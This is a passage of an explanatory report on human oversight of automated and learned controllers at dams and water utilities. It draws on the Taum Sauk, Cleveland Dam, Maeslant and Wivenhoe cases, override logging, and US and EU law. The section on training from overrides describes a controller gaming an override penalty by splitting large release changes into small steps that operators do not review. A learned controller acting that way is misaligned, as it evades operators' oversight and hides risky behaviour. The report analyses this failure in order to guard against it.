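| Working manual control | A switch that bypasses the program | Ordinary gate controls, within the river's capacity |
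| Practised operator | Regular drills | Someone who can still write a plan unaided |

Suppose a gate starts to open by mistake and the water reaches people on the riverbank in three minutes. The alarm takes 30 seconds to sound, the operator spends a minute checking a camera, and the gate needs three minutes to close. The total is four and a half minutes, so the override fails even though the alarm was correct and the operator made no mistake. A mechanical stop that limits how far the gate can open would help much more than drills, which might save a few seconds.

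Under a seasonal plan, operators may not notice a slow build-up, such as the 24 extra units that harmless-looking weekly changes added to the small reservoir. With an inflow of 15 units a week, the largest safe release of 20 and evaporation of 1 lower storage by only 6 a week, so removing the extra 24 takes four weeks. The operator therefore has to step in a month before the flood, too early for any weather forecast to predict it. An alarm that goes off when storage exceeds a written limit for the date would help more than one that goes off only when the water is high.

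Manual control also requires the plant to be in a state that a person can manage. Suppose the pump operators in Worms expect 8 metres of water in their tanks before the morning peak, but take over from a learned controller when the tanks are at 3.1 metres. They start the day about 7,800 cubic metres short. A utility that wants its staff to be able to take over at any time therefore has to limit how far the controller can move water levels from those the staff are used to.

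### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water into a hilltop reservoir. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir, which had no spillway. Water poured over the wall and eroded the rock bank beneath, opening a gap 200 metres wide, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent. Both Taum Sauk and Cleveland Dam relied on conventional control programs, not machine learning.

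*Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of FERC, the US energy regulator, gives the heights that explain the failure.

| | Elevation (feet) |
| --- | --- |
| Highest reading on the level gauges | 1,593.7 |
| Reading at which the program would stop the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |
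| Highest water level, estimated | 1,597.6 to 1,597.8 |

The gauges hung in plastic pipes inside the reservoir. The fastenings had failed, and the pipes had bent and lifted the gauges, which therefore read about 4 feet (1.2 metres) too low. The readings sent to the control program indicated that the reservoir still had room.

Staff had discovered the bent pipes ten weeks earlier. As a precaution, they lowered the pump shutoff level by 2 feet. They also planned a repair, but had trouble scheduling a diver. The 2-foot margin was enough only if the error stayed small, and the error grew to twice the margin.

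Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps if water touched them, but both were higher than the lowest part of the wall. In September, staff had confirmed that the probes were 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall beside them, but the wall had settled unevenly and its lowest panel was about a foot lower.

The program had originally stopped the pumps if either probe got wet. After several false trips, a contractor added a 60-second delay and later required both probes to be wet. The lower probe produced no alarm on its own and left no entry in the log. FERC found no formal process for controlling or testing such changes. It calculated that the original logic with a ten-second delay would have kept at least 9 centimetres of water from going over the wall, but the water would already have been 12 centimetres above the lowest panel by the time the pumps stopped.

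The operators worked from a remote control centre, where their display showed a level below the true one, along with signs that something was wrong. At 11:20 the night before, the indicated level fell by 1.5 feet in one minute while both pumps were filling the reservoir. Over the next 20 minutes it rose by about a foot from its earlier reading of 1,549 feet, when normal pumping would have added 2.5 feet. The system recorded the rate of change but had no alarm for an implausible one. Readings from a second pressure gauge, on the pipe to the powerhouse, had also begun to diverge further from those of the reservoir gauges on 2 and 13 December.

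An override could have prevented this disaster, because the strange readings began almost six hours before the breach and stopping the pumps was easy. But the operators lacked a correct alarm and a reason to distrust the display. After the breach, the control-room operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38 and phoned the superintendent at 5:40, when the reservoir was nearly empty.

An incident in September shows the value of independent information. A technician at the reservoir saw wind-driven waves going over the wall and phoned the control centre. The operator there called the plant superintendent for confirmation, then started the generators to lower the water level. The superintendent thought that about half an hour might have passed between the sighting and the response. That was fast enough for waves, but an operator with clear authority to act alone would have responded sooner.

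A learned controller that used the same gauges would also have kept pumping, with or without a shield. The simplest protection was a check that compared the rise in level with the amount pumped, which would have worked with any controller.

### Cleveland Dam, 2020

Cleveland Dam supplies drinking water to the Vancouver region. Its spillway has a drum gate, a hollow steel gate that floats on water in a chamber beneath it and opens by sinking. The gate normally adjusted automatically, and staff could control it from a remote control room. At about 1:40 p.m. on 1 October 2020, it opened unexpectedly. The flow in the river below rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres per second, according to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, which the owner's staff reviewed. The water swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and son.

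Metro Vancouver (2020), the regional authority that owns the dam, said the next day that the gate had been undergoing maintenance. It then reported in its preliminary findings that human error in programming the gate's control system was the clearest contributing factor. The authority took responsibility and later dismissed three employees.

The control room probably had signs that the gate was moving. After an unexpected release in 2002, the authority had installed a river gauge below the dam, extra sensors for the gate's position, more video cameras and internal alarms. The case study doesn't say which alarms sounded on the day or how quickly anyone responded. According to Daily Hive, staff took back control by raising the gate manually, which stopped the flow.

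By then it was too late for the people in the river. One witness said the water rose about 3 metres within three minutes. A faster override would have shortened the flood and might have made rescues easier, but it could hardly have taken effect before the first wave arrived. For the people in the river, the system was in the fourth degree of authority, even though it had a working manual control.

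Better protection would have required earlier safeguards. A physical lock on the gate during maintenance could have kept a programming error from moving it, and a siren could have given people a chance to leave. The authority had considered a public warning system after the 2002 release but decided against it because of technical difficulties. Its lockout procedures from that time were for workers in the river channel. In 2021, it added an emergency override for the gate and public alarms, signs and fences.

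Newer automation may not solve the problem. In 2001, the gate opened unexpectedly and trapped four anglers, and the authority responded by replacing its mechanical controls with an electronic automatic system. In 2020, the programming of a system of that kind failed.

### The Maeslant barrier and the case against relying on people

The Maeslant storm-surge barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea with two floating walls, which a computer closes without any human decision. The computer uses weather and water-level measurements to forecast water levels. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, it updates its forecast for the next 24 hours every ten minutes. *Maeslant Barrier*, by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, says it closes if the forecast exceeds 3 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht.

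The deciding computer then sends instructions to separate control systems, which flood the docks where the walls rest, open the dock doors, push the walls into the river and let water into them until they sink. According to Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, if the harbour control centre fails to confirm a message about an approaching closure within a time limit, the computer issues a warning and continues with the closure.

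The barrier belongs to the third degree because people can still intervene. A team is on hand to monitor every expected closure. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator interface for manual control and a more local way to run individual devices.

The decision was automated to make it more reliable. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) puts the human failure rate for a complex task, such as deciding on a closure and carrying it out, at one in a thousand. The decision system's failure rate for closing the barrier had to be below one in 10,000, less than a tenth of the human rate. For reopening it, the rate had to be below one in 100,000, because river water building up behind the closed walls could destroy them.

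The figure of one in a thousand is a general estimate, not a measurement of barrier crews, and two of the three authors worked for the company that built the system. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a Dutch government review of the control systems, gives the legal limit for the whole barrier as one failure in 100 closures, so even if crews did fail once in a thousand times, they would use up only a tenth of that limit.

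The stronger argument for a fixed rule is that a crew would face its hardest decision with almost no experience, because the barrier has one test closure a year and rarely closes for a storm. The crew would also be under pressure both to close the barrier and to keep it open, since a needless closure costs millions in lost shipping and can cause flooding from the Rhine. A fixed rule also avoids the risk that operators will be tired or hesitate, especially at night.

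This case supports automating a short written rule that engineers have examined for decades. Beers and colleagues checked 40 required properties of the software that moves the walls, including its manual modes, and 36 held immediately. They also found a flaw in the design document that would let too many pumps run for the available electricity when some had failed. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing found about 2,100 incidents at this barrier and its neighbour over twelve years. It could trace none of them to faults in the movement software it reviewed, but it could examine only part of the log files. A neural network trained to choose releases has no comparable written rule to check and no comparable operating record.

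Automation hasn't removed the need for reliable people either. In *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) lists the unverified reliability of human interventions among three factors that the barrier's official risk analysis handles poorly. Depending on these factors, the real chance that the barrier fails to close could range from half the estimate to ten times it.

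### When forecasts and written rules fail

The threshold at Rotterdam works because the decision depends mostly on one forecast quantity. Operating a large reservoir during a flood involves more judgement. Koo explains that staff at K-water, which runs South Korea's multipurpose dams, can set aside the normal operating rules in a critical situation. Legal and operational guidelines rarely state the objectives clearly, and operators change their priorities as a flood develops. A controller with one fixed objective would not account for those changes.

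According to Koo, this flexibility works well when the forecasts are accurate or the decision-makers are experienced. Time pressure often prevents staff from reviewing enough scenarios to find the best release. Koo therefore presents the new control methods as tools to reduce operators' stress and improve their decisions, not as replacements for manual operation.

An operator could also do better than a written limit. At the small reservoir, a shield's absolute limit on releases blocked the action that would have kept water from flowing over the dam. An operator who learns from a colleague upstream that the flood has already passed the first gauge has good reason to overrule the shield.

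If the operator has only the same forecast as the controller, the advantage mostly disappears, because neither has warning of a storm that the forecast missed. Human judgement adds most when people have information that the program lacks, as did the technician who saw water going over the wall at Taum Sauk, and when they have hours to act on it.

### Over-trust and lost skill

When an operator must approve every recommendation, the approval can become a formality. Suppose an advisory system makes one recommendation a day and one in 200 is dangerous. An operator who checks them all will go more than six months on average before finding a dangerous one, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. A utility can measure how well its operators check by putting deliberately bad recommendations into simulator exercises and counting how many they catch.

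CISA warns that staff who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI also missed, and may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Its guidance includes no measurements of either effect, and studies of water operators working with learned controllers are very hard to find, so the size of the problem in a control room is unknown. Losing manual skills is plausible, though. If a program runs a plant for 360 days a year and five operators share the other five days, each gets one day of manual practice a year, about as often as the Maeslant barrier is tested.

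CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Scheduled days of manual operation would also help, though they would use somewhat more energy. Some of these days would have to include difficult conditions, because running the pumps by hand on a quiet day does little to prepare operators for a burst main.

The engineers who maintain a system can lose skills too. Goorden and colleagues report that Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners no longer know enough about the mathematical languages used to specify the Maeslant system in the 1990s. The software still works, but it has become harder to change safely.

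Too many false alarms make operators trust alarms too little. Suppose a dangerous gate fault happens once in ten years, and its alarm always detects the fault but also goes off by mistake on 1% of days. Over ten years, operators will hear about 36 false alarms for each real one. They will learn to ignore the alarm, or someone will add a delay to it, as at Taum Sauk. CISA advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often real events occur.

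Explanation tools are meant to help operators decide when to trust a controller. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer questions about a SAC controller for four connected water tanks, a standard laboratory problem. An operator can ask which measurements most influenced an action, what is expected to happen next under the controller, or what would follow from a different choice. The system chose the right analysis for 96.7% of questions. This figure measures how well it interprets questions, and is little evidence of whether its answers would help operators make better decisions.

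Its treatment of words such as "conservative" shows a possible trap. To simulate a more conservative controller, it makes each action change more gradually:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

With α = 0.5, a release that should jump from 10 to 20 goes to 15 and then to 17.5. This is sensible for tanks that need steady levels. But when a flood is approaching a dam, increasing the release slowly is more dangerous than increasing it at once, so an operator who asked for a cautious alternative could get the riskier option.

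An explanation can also describe the controller's reasoning accurately and still be wrong about the plant. If a learned controller had been running Taum Sauk, it could have truthfully explained that it kept pumping because the sensors read 1,593 feet, even though that reading was wrong. It would have been more useful to show operators the evidence against the reading, such as the implausible rate of filling. CISA considers it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for industrial control.

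### Logging overrides and training on them

A useful record of an override contains the controller's proposal, the operator's replacement, the readings both relied on, the times, and the operator's reason. The reason is the most important of these for improving the controller, and the only one that software can't record automatically. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who did what.

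Engineers may want to train the controller on records of which proposals operators approved or rejected, but approval is weak evidence that a proposal was good. Suppose operators have time to check only 40 of 100 proposals and reject five. If the other 60 are of similar quality, seven or eight of them should also have been rejected, but the log records all 60 as approved.

The controller can also learn the wrong lesson from a justified override. Suppose that holding a reservoir at 85 earns 12 points a week and holding it at 79 earns 10. Operators sometimes lower the reservoir when it is above 80 and a storm is forecast. At 85, this happens in half of all weeks and reduces the reward by 6 points each time. Holding the reservoir at 85 then earns only 9 points a week on average, so the controller learns to stay at 79. The overrides stop, which looks like success in the log, but the controller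 has learned nothing about storms. It will still hold the reservoir at 79 when a larger storm requires a level of 60.

Subtracting points for each override makes this worse, because the controller then gains from any behaviour that operators don't stop. If operators examine only changes in release larger than 5 units, a policy that would otherwise raise the release by 8 can avoid the penalty by raising it in two steps of 4. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours the policy that loses fewer points.

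It is safer to keep overrides out of the reward and use them as test cases. Engineers can group the overrides by the operators' reasons, then correct the objective or add the missing information. After retraining the policy in the simulator, they can check its proposals in the situations where operators had stepped in. They should also simulate what the rejected proposals would have done, since operators make mistakes too.

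## Legal authority over gates, pumps and learned controllers

A dam's operating manual is a specification, much like the reward of a learning controller. It lists objectives, sets limits, and ties releases to the water level and the date. Both can be out of date or lead to the wrong release, but only the manual has legal consequences. It affects who may depart from the planned releases, and a court may use it after a flood to judge what the operators did.

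### Water control manuals and approved deviations

eCFR's *Water control management (ER 1110-2-240)*, the US federal rule on how the Army Corps of Engineers manages water, requires a manual for every reservoir the Corps supervises. The core of the manual is the water control plan, which usually sets out storage and release limits as graphs and tables with short written instructions. District staff write the manual, and the commander of the regional division approves it. Before changing the plan, the Corps has to hold a public meeting and explain the proposal at least 30 days in advance.

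A neural network doesn't fit this format well because residents can't check a release against thousands of parameters the way they can look up a permitted storage level on a graph. If a district adopted the network as the plan, retraining it would arguably change the plan and require another meeting and approval. It would be simpler to keep the written limits as the plan and use the network to choose releases within them.

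A district can also request a deviation, which is a temporary departure from the plan. According to GAO's *Additional Steps Needed for Review and Revision of Water Control Manuals* (2016), the district analyses the risks before the division commander decides. If the deviation lasts more than three years, the Corps must revise the manual. If the Corps regulates the flood space at a dam it doesn't own, the owner may temporarily depart from the rules in an emergency, for example to protect the dam. At the small reservoir from the earlier examples, that exception could let the owner release 24 units instead of 20 to keep water from flowing over the top of the dam.

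Districts do not always follow this procedure. GAO found a district that was running one reservoir 22 feet (6.7 metres) above the level in its approved plan because sediment had built up. The staff had not requested a deviation, and relied on handwritten notes and institutional knowledge. They had asked for money to revise several outdated manuals but had not received it. Another district spent more than $10 million and 25 years revising one manual for several projects, mainly because of litigation.

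A controller trained to follow the outdated plan would try to lower that reservoir by 22 feet. One trained on the operating record would copy a sensible practice that nobody had formally approved. Engineers therefore need to determine which rules apply before they train a controller.

### Wider discretion at Lake Mendocino

Many learned controllers use forecasts to choose releases, which US rules have traditionally discouraged. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a 2016 US Army Corps of Engineers regulation under which forecasts may be used for planning, but releases should follow observed conditions as far as practicable. A 2024 law directs the Corps to include forecast-informed operation, as far as practicable, whenever it updates a manual.

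The Lake Mendocino manual was the first to formally allow operators to use forecasts. In 2007, the lake's operator had kept more water than the rule curve allowed. Researchers first tested forecast-based operation in simulations with past forecasts. In January 2019, the Corps' South Pacific Division approved a major deviation (Coleman, 2019, *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*). More approved deviations followed, and the Corps adopted the new manual in October 2025.

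In winter, the water supply pool still ends at 68,400 acre-feet (84 million cubic metres), and the space above it is for floods. Water managers may now store up to 11,650 acre-feet in that space, about a quarter of it, when the forecast indicates that this is safe. The amount depends on how far ahead the forecasts are reliable. Talbot and Yeates allow two days to release the extra water, at an average of about 83 cubic metres per second, and one to three days for it to pass the flood-prone town of Guerneville, so the forecast has to be reliable three to five days ahead.

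*A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, reports that forecast-informed operation increased storage by 19% after one winter. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) gives the same figure for the 2020 water year, the third driest in 127 years. Results from such a dry year are good evidence of the benefit to water supply but provide little evidence about flood risk. The 2025 water year was a better test of flood management, because managers used forecasts to empty flood space five times. Other regions may not get the same results, because rain forecasts are more reliable on the West Coast than in the central and southeastern states.

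Sonoma Water, the local water agency, runs a forecasting tool every day and uses it to recommend releases, but the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) leaves full control and authority, including the new discretion, with the Corps' human operators. A learned controller could take over the advisory role without changing who decides. It could also go through the same stages of approval. According to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, those stages took more than six years at Lake Mendocino, and nearby Lake Sonoma still operates under a temporary deviation.

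South Korean operators have more freedom during a flood than American ones because they can set aside their normal rules in a critical situation. Koo describes those rules as often based on common-sense practices. The US emergency exception narrows the difference, but an American district that wants to change its routine for a season needs a risk analysis and a commander's approval, which also leave a record of why it departed from the plan. South Korea's looser guidelines may make it harder to show afterwards whether a departure was right.

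### The Brisbane flood of January 2011

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, serves both water supply and flood control. Its flood manual ranked dam safety and protecting urban areas above both keeping low rural bridges open and ending the flood with a full reservoir.

The manual set out strategies based on these priorities. Strategy W1 applied up to a lake level of 68.5 metres and kept the bridges open. Strategy W3 put urban areas first and treated 4,000 cubic metres per second at the suburb of Moggill as the flow at which homes would begin to flood. Above 74 metres, dam safety took priority.

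According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the flood engineers stopped releases on 2 January, although the lake was above its normal full level. From the next day, forecasts of heavy rain grew steadily worse. The engineers resumed releases on 7 January but kept them low enough to avoid flooding the remaining bridges, even after the lake passed 68.5 metres the next morning. Between 9 and 11 January, 350 to 400 millimetres of rain fell above the dams. The lake rose past 74 metres, and the engineers had to release up to 7,464 cubic metres per second.

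At Moggill, the flow peaked at 10,420 to 10,700 cubic metres per second, of which Wivenhoe contributed 4,200 to 5,300. The other rivers therefore supplied at least 5,100, enough to exceed the flooding threshold without Wivenhoe. Some homes would have flooded whatever the engineers did, so the legal dispute was about how much worse their decisions had made the flooding.

### The 2019 judgment and the 2021 appeal

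A sports shop sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses, arguing that the manual required the engineers to choose a strategy using the lake level predicted with forecast rain included. The defendants were Seqwater, which owned the dam, its contractor SunWater, and the State of Queensland. Each employed at least one of the four engineers. The defendants replied that forecasts were too uncertain and that the engineers had properly relied on rain that had already fallen.

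The judge largely accepted the shop's reading of the manual, which referred to rainfall forecasts twelve times and required engineers to use the "best forecast rainfall" to predict lake levels. The engineers had helped to write the manual, yet they planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead. The optimiser at Daecheong similarly looked only six hours ahead and missed later violations. The engineers also held water back because of forecast rain below the dams, but ignored forecast rain above the dams that would fill them.

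Engineers still had some choice of forecast. The one-day forecast was the most accurate but covered too short a period for planning releases. The judge held that a competent engineer could have rejected the eight-day forecast as unreliable but had to use the four-day one and allow for its uncertainty.

Most of the manual did not have the force of law, but it largely determined what counted as reasonable care. A Queensland statute also protected the dam's owner from liability if the owner followed the manual honestly and without negligence. All the relevant experts agreed that flood engineers had to follow the manual, and the judge held that disagreeing with it did not excuse them from doing so. In November 2019, the court found the engineers negligent and their three employers liable. The judge allowed for stress and hindsight, but concluded that the engineers had failed to follow the manual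 throughout the flood, which was different from making mistakes under pressure.

At many Corps dams in the United States, the expected practice would have been to base releases on rain that had already fallen. The judge found that each dam's manual usually specifies whether to use forecasts, so the engineers on duty do not make that choice.

Seqwater and SunWater both appealed. SunWater and the state then settled with the shop. Its law firm, Maurice Blackburn, says a judge approved the settlement in May 2021, leaving Seqwater as the only appellant. The New South Wales Court of Appeal set aside the earlier decision in September 2021, according to the Australian Water Association's *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*.

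*Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the Queensland government's lawyers at Crown Law, explains that the trial judge had assessed the engineers against the standard of competent professionals, while the appeal court applied a more lenient test to Seqwater as a public authority. Under that test, Seqwater would be liable only if no such authority could properly have considered its conduct reasonable. The appeal court also took into account that Seqwater's engineers had followed the strategy set by the senior flood engineer, who worked for SunWater. Crown Law noted at the time that the case might still go to Australia's High Court.

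### Following or rejecting a program's advice

Neither ruling concerned advice from a learned controller, so any lesson they offer engineers who use one is inferred. The law also differs between countries.

If the small reservoir's manual caps storage at 61 units in the flood season and a learned controller recommends 70 because the forecast is dry, an engineer who follows the recommendation without an approved deviation violates the manual. The controller's good record in simulation would probably be a weak defence, for the same reason that disagreeing with the manual was no defence in the 2019 judgment.

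If the controller recommends 55 and the engineer stays at 61, the engineer has kept to the cap. Rejecting the advice is then a matter of professional judgement, unless the manual requires engineers to use it. In that case, reading the advice and carrying on as before might not be enough. The Wivenhoe defendants argued that their engineers had used forecasts for "situational awareness", but the judge found that the engineers had in substance ignored the forecasts.

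An engineer who had logged a reason for each override at the time would be in a stronger legal position. One Wivenhoe engineer could not remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood, and the judge accepted the evidence of two others on disputed points only if something independent supported it.

The same log could also help plaintiffs. The shop's expert had to construct ten simulations of how competent engineers might have run the dams, then defend them through 22 days of cross-examination, partly against the charge of hindsight, and the judge accepted three. If the controller recommended an alternative before the flood and the engineer rejected it, plaintiffs could cite that recommendation without being accused of hindsight, although a court would still have to decide whether a competent engineer should have followed it.

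A utility may find it hard to pass its losses on to a software supplier. Seqwater tried to recover its losses from SunWater under their contract, but the trial judge held that the contract excluded such "consequential loss". A contract for a learned controller could contain the same exclusion.

The appeal decision helps public operators, but the lenient test might not apply to a private company. It's also uncertain whether a court would give an engineer credit for following a program's plan, as the appeal court did for following a senior colleague's strategy. The engineer's case would be stronger if the manual gave the program a defined role and a named engineer had approved the plan.

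### Water supply under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. The second is AI with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, unless the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

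The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components used in managing and operating the water supply, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains. Under the Act's 2024 text, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, adds that in critical infrastructure such components directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example.

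Applied to three learned systems, the 2024 wording gives these likely answers:

| | Pump scheduler | Pressure monitor | Dam-release optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes, but a fixed alarm threshold is not | Yes, but a written rule curve is not |
| Does it serve the water supply? | Yes | Yes | Yes at a supply dam, doubtful at a dam used only for floods |
| Is it a safety component? | Probably not, if it only cuts costs and other controls protect pressure and tank levels | Yes, if it warns of dangerous pressure | Probably not if it plans seasonal revenue; arguable if it keeps the lake below its safe maximum |
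| High-risk? | Usually not | Probably | Uncertain |

The dam-release optimiser is the hardest case to classify. It fits the definition because its failure could endanger a whole town. But if it chooses every release, the dam can't operate without it or a replacement, so under Recital 55 it may look like ordinary control equipment. A learned shield that only blocked dangerous releases would fit the recital better, although the optimiser could do more damage. The list also omits flood control, so an optimiser at a dam that supplies neither water nor electricity could fall outside this part of the Act, however dangerous it was.

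A supplier might claim the no-significant-risk exception for a system that only advises operators. The claim would be weaker if operators approved nearly every recommendation without checking it.

These answers could change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, says the notion of a safety component should be "targeted". This suggests a narrower reading, especially for systems that mainly optimise costs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

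AI built into a pump or gate may fall under machinery law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime and directs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

### Human oversight and the postponed duties

Article 14 of the Act, as adopted, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

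Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a pump controller that acts unless someone stops it could comply. A stop button alone would do little to make oversight effective at a gate that can endanger people within three minutes. A supplier would probably need a mechanical limit or a slower gate as well.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026, because the July amendment postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027; the original date was 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

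| Duty under the Act | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Apply, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Apply |
| Transparency duties | Generally apply since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for water-supply safety components, including human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

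Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. Neither has much effect on a pump scheduler. If a utility uses a commercial language model to forecast demand, for example, the duties fall mainly on the model's developer.

Under the 2024 text, a system installed before the high-risk duties take effect is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A utility that retrains its controller every year would need to know whether retraining counts as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which could matter to publicly owned utilities.

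In the United States, guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in industrial control is voluntary. Operators at an Army Corps of Engineers dam must still follow the water control manual and the deviation procedure, whether a person or a neural network calculated the release.
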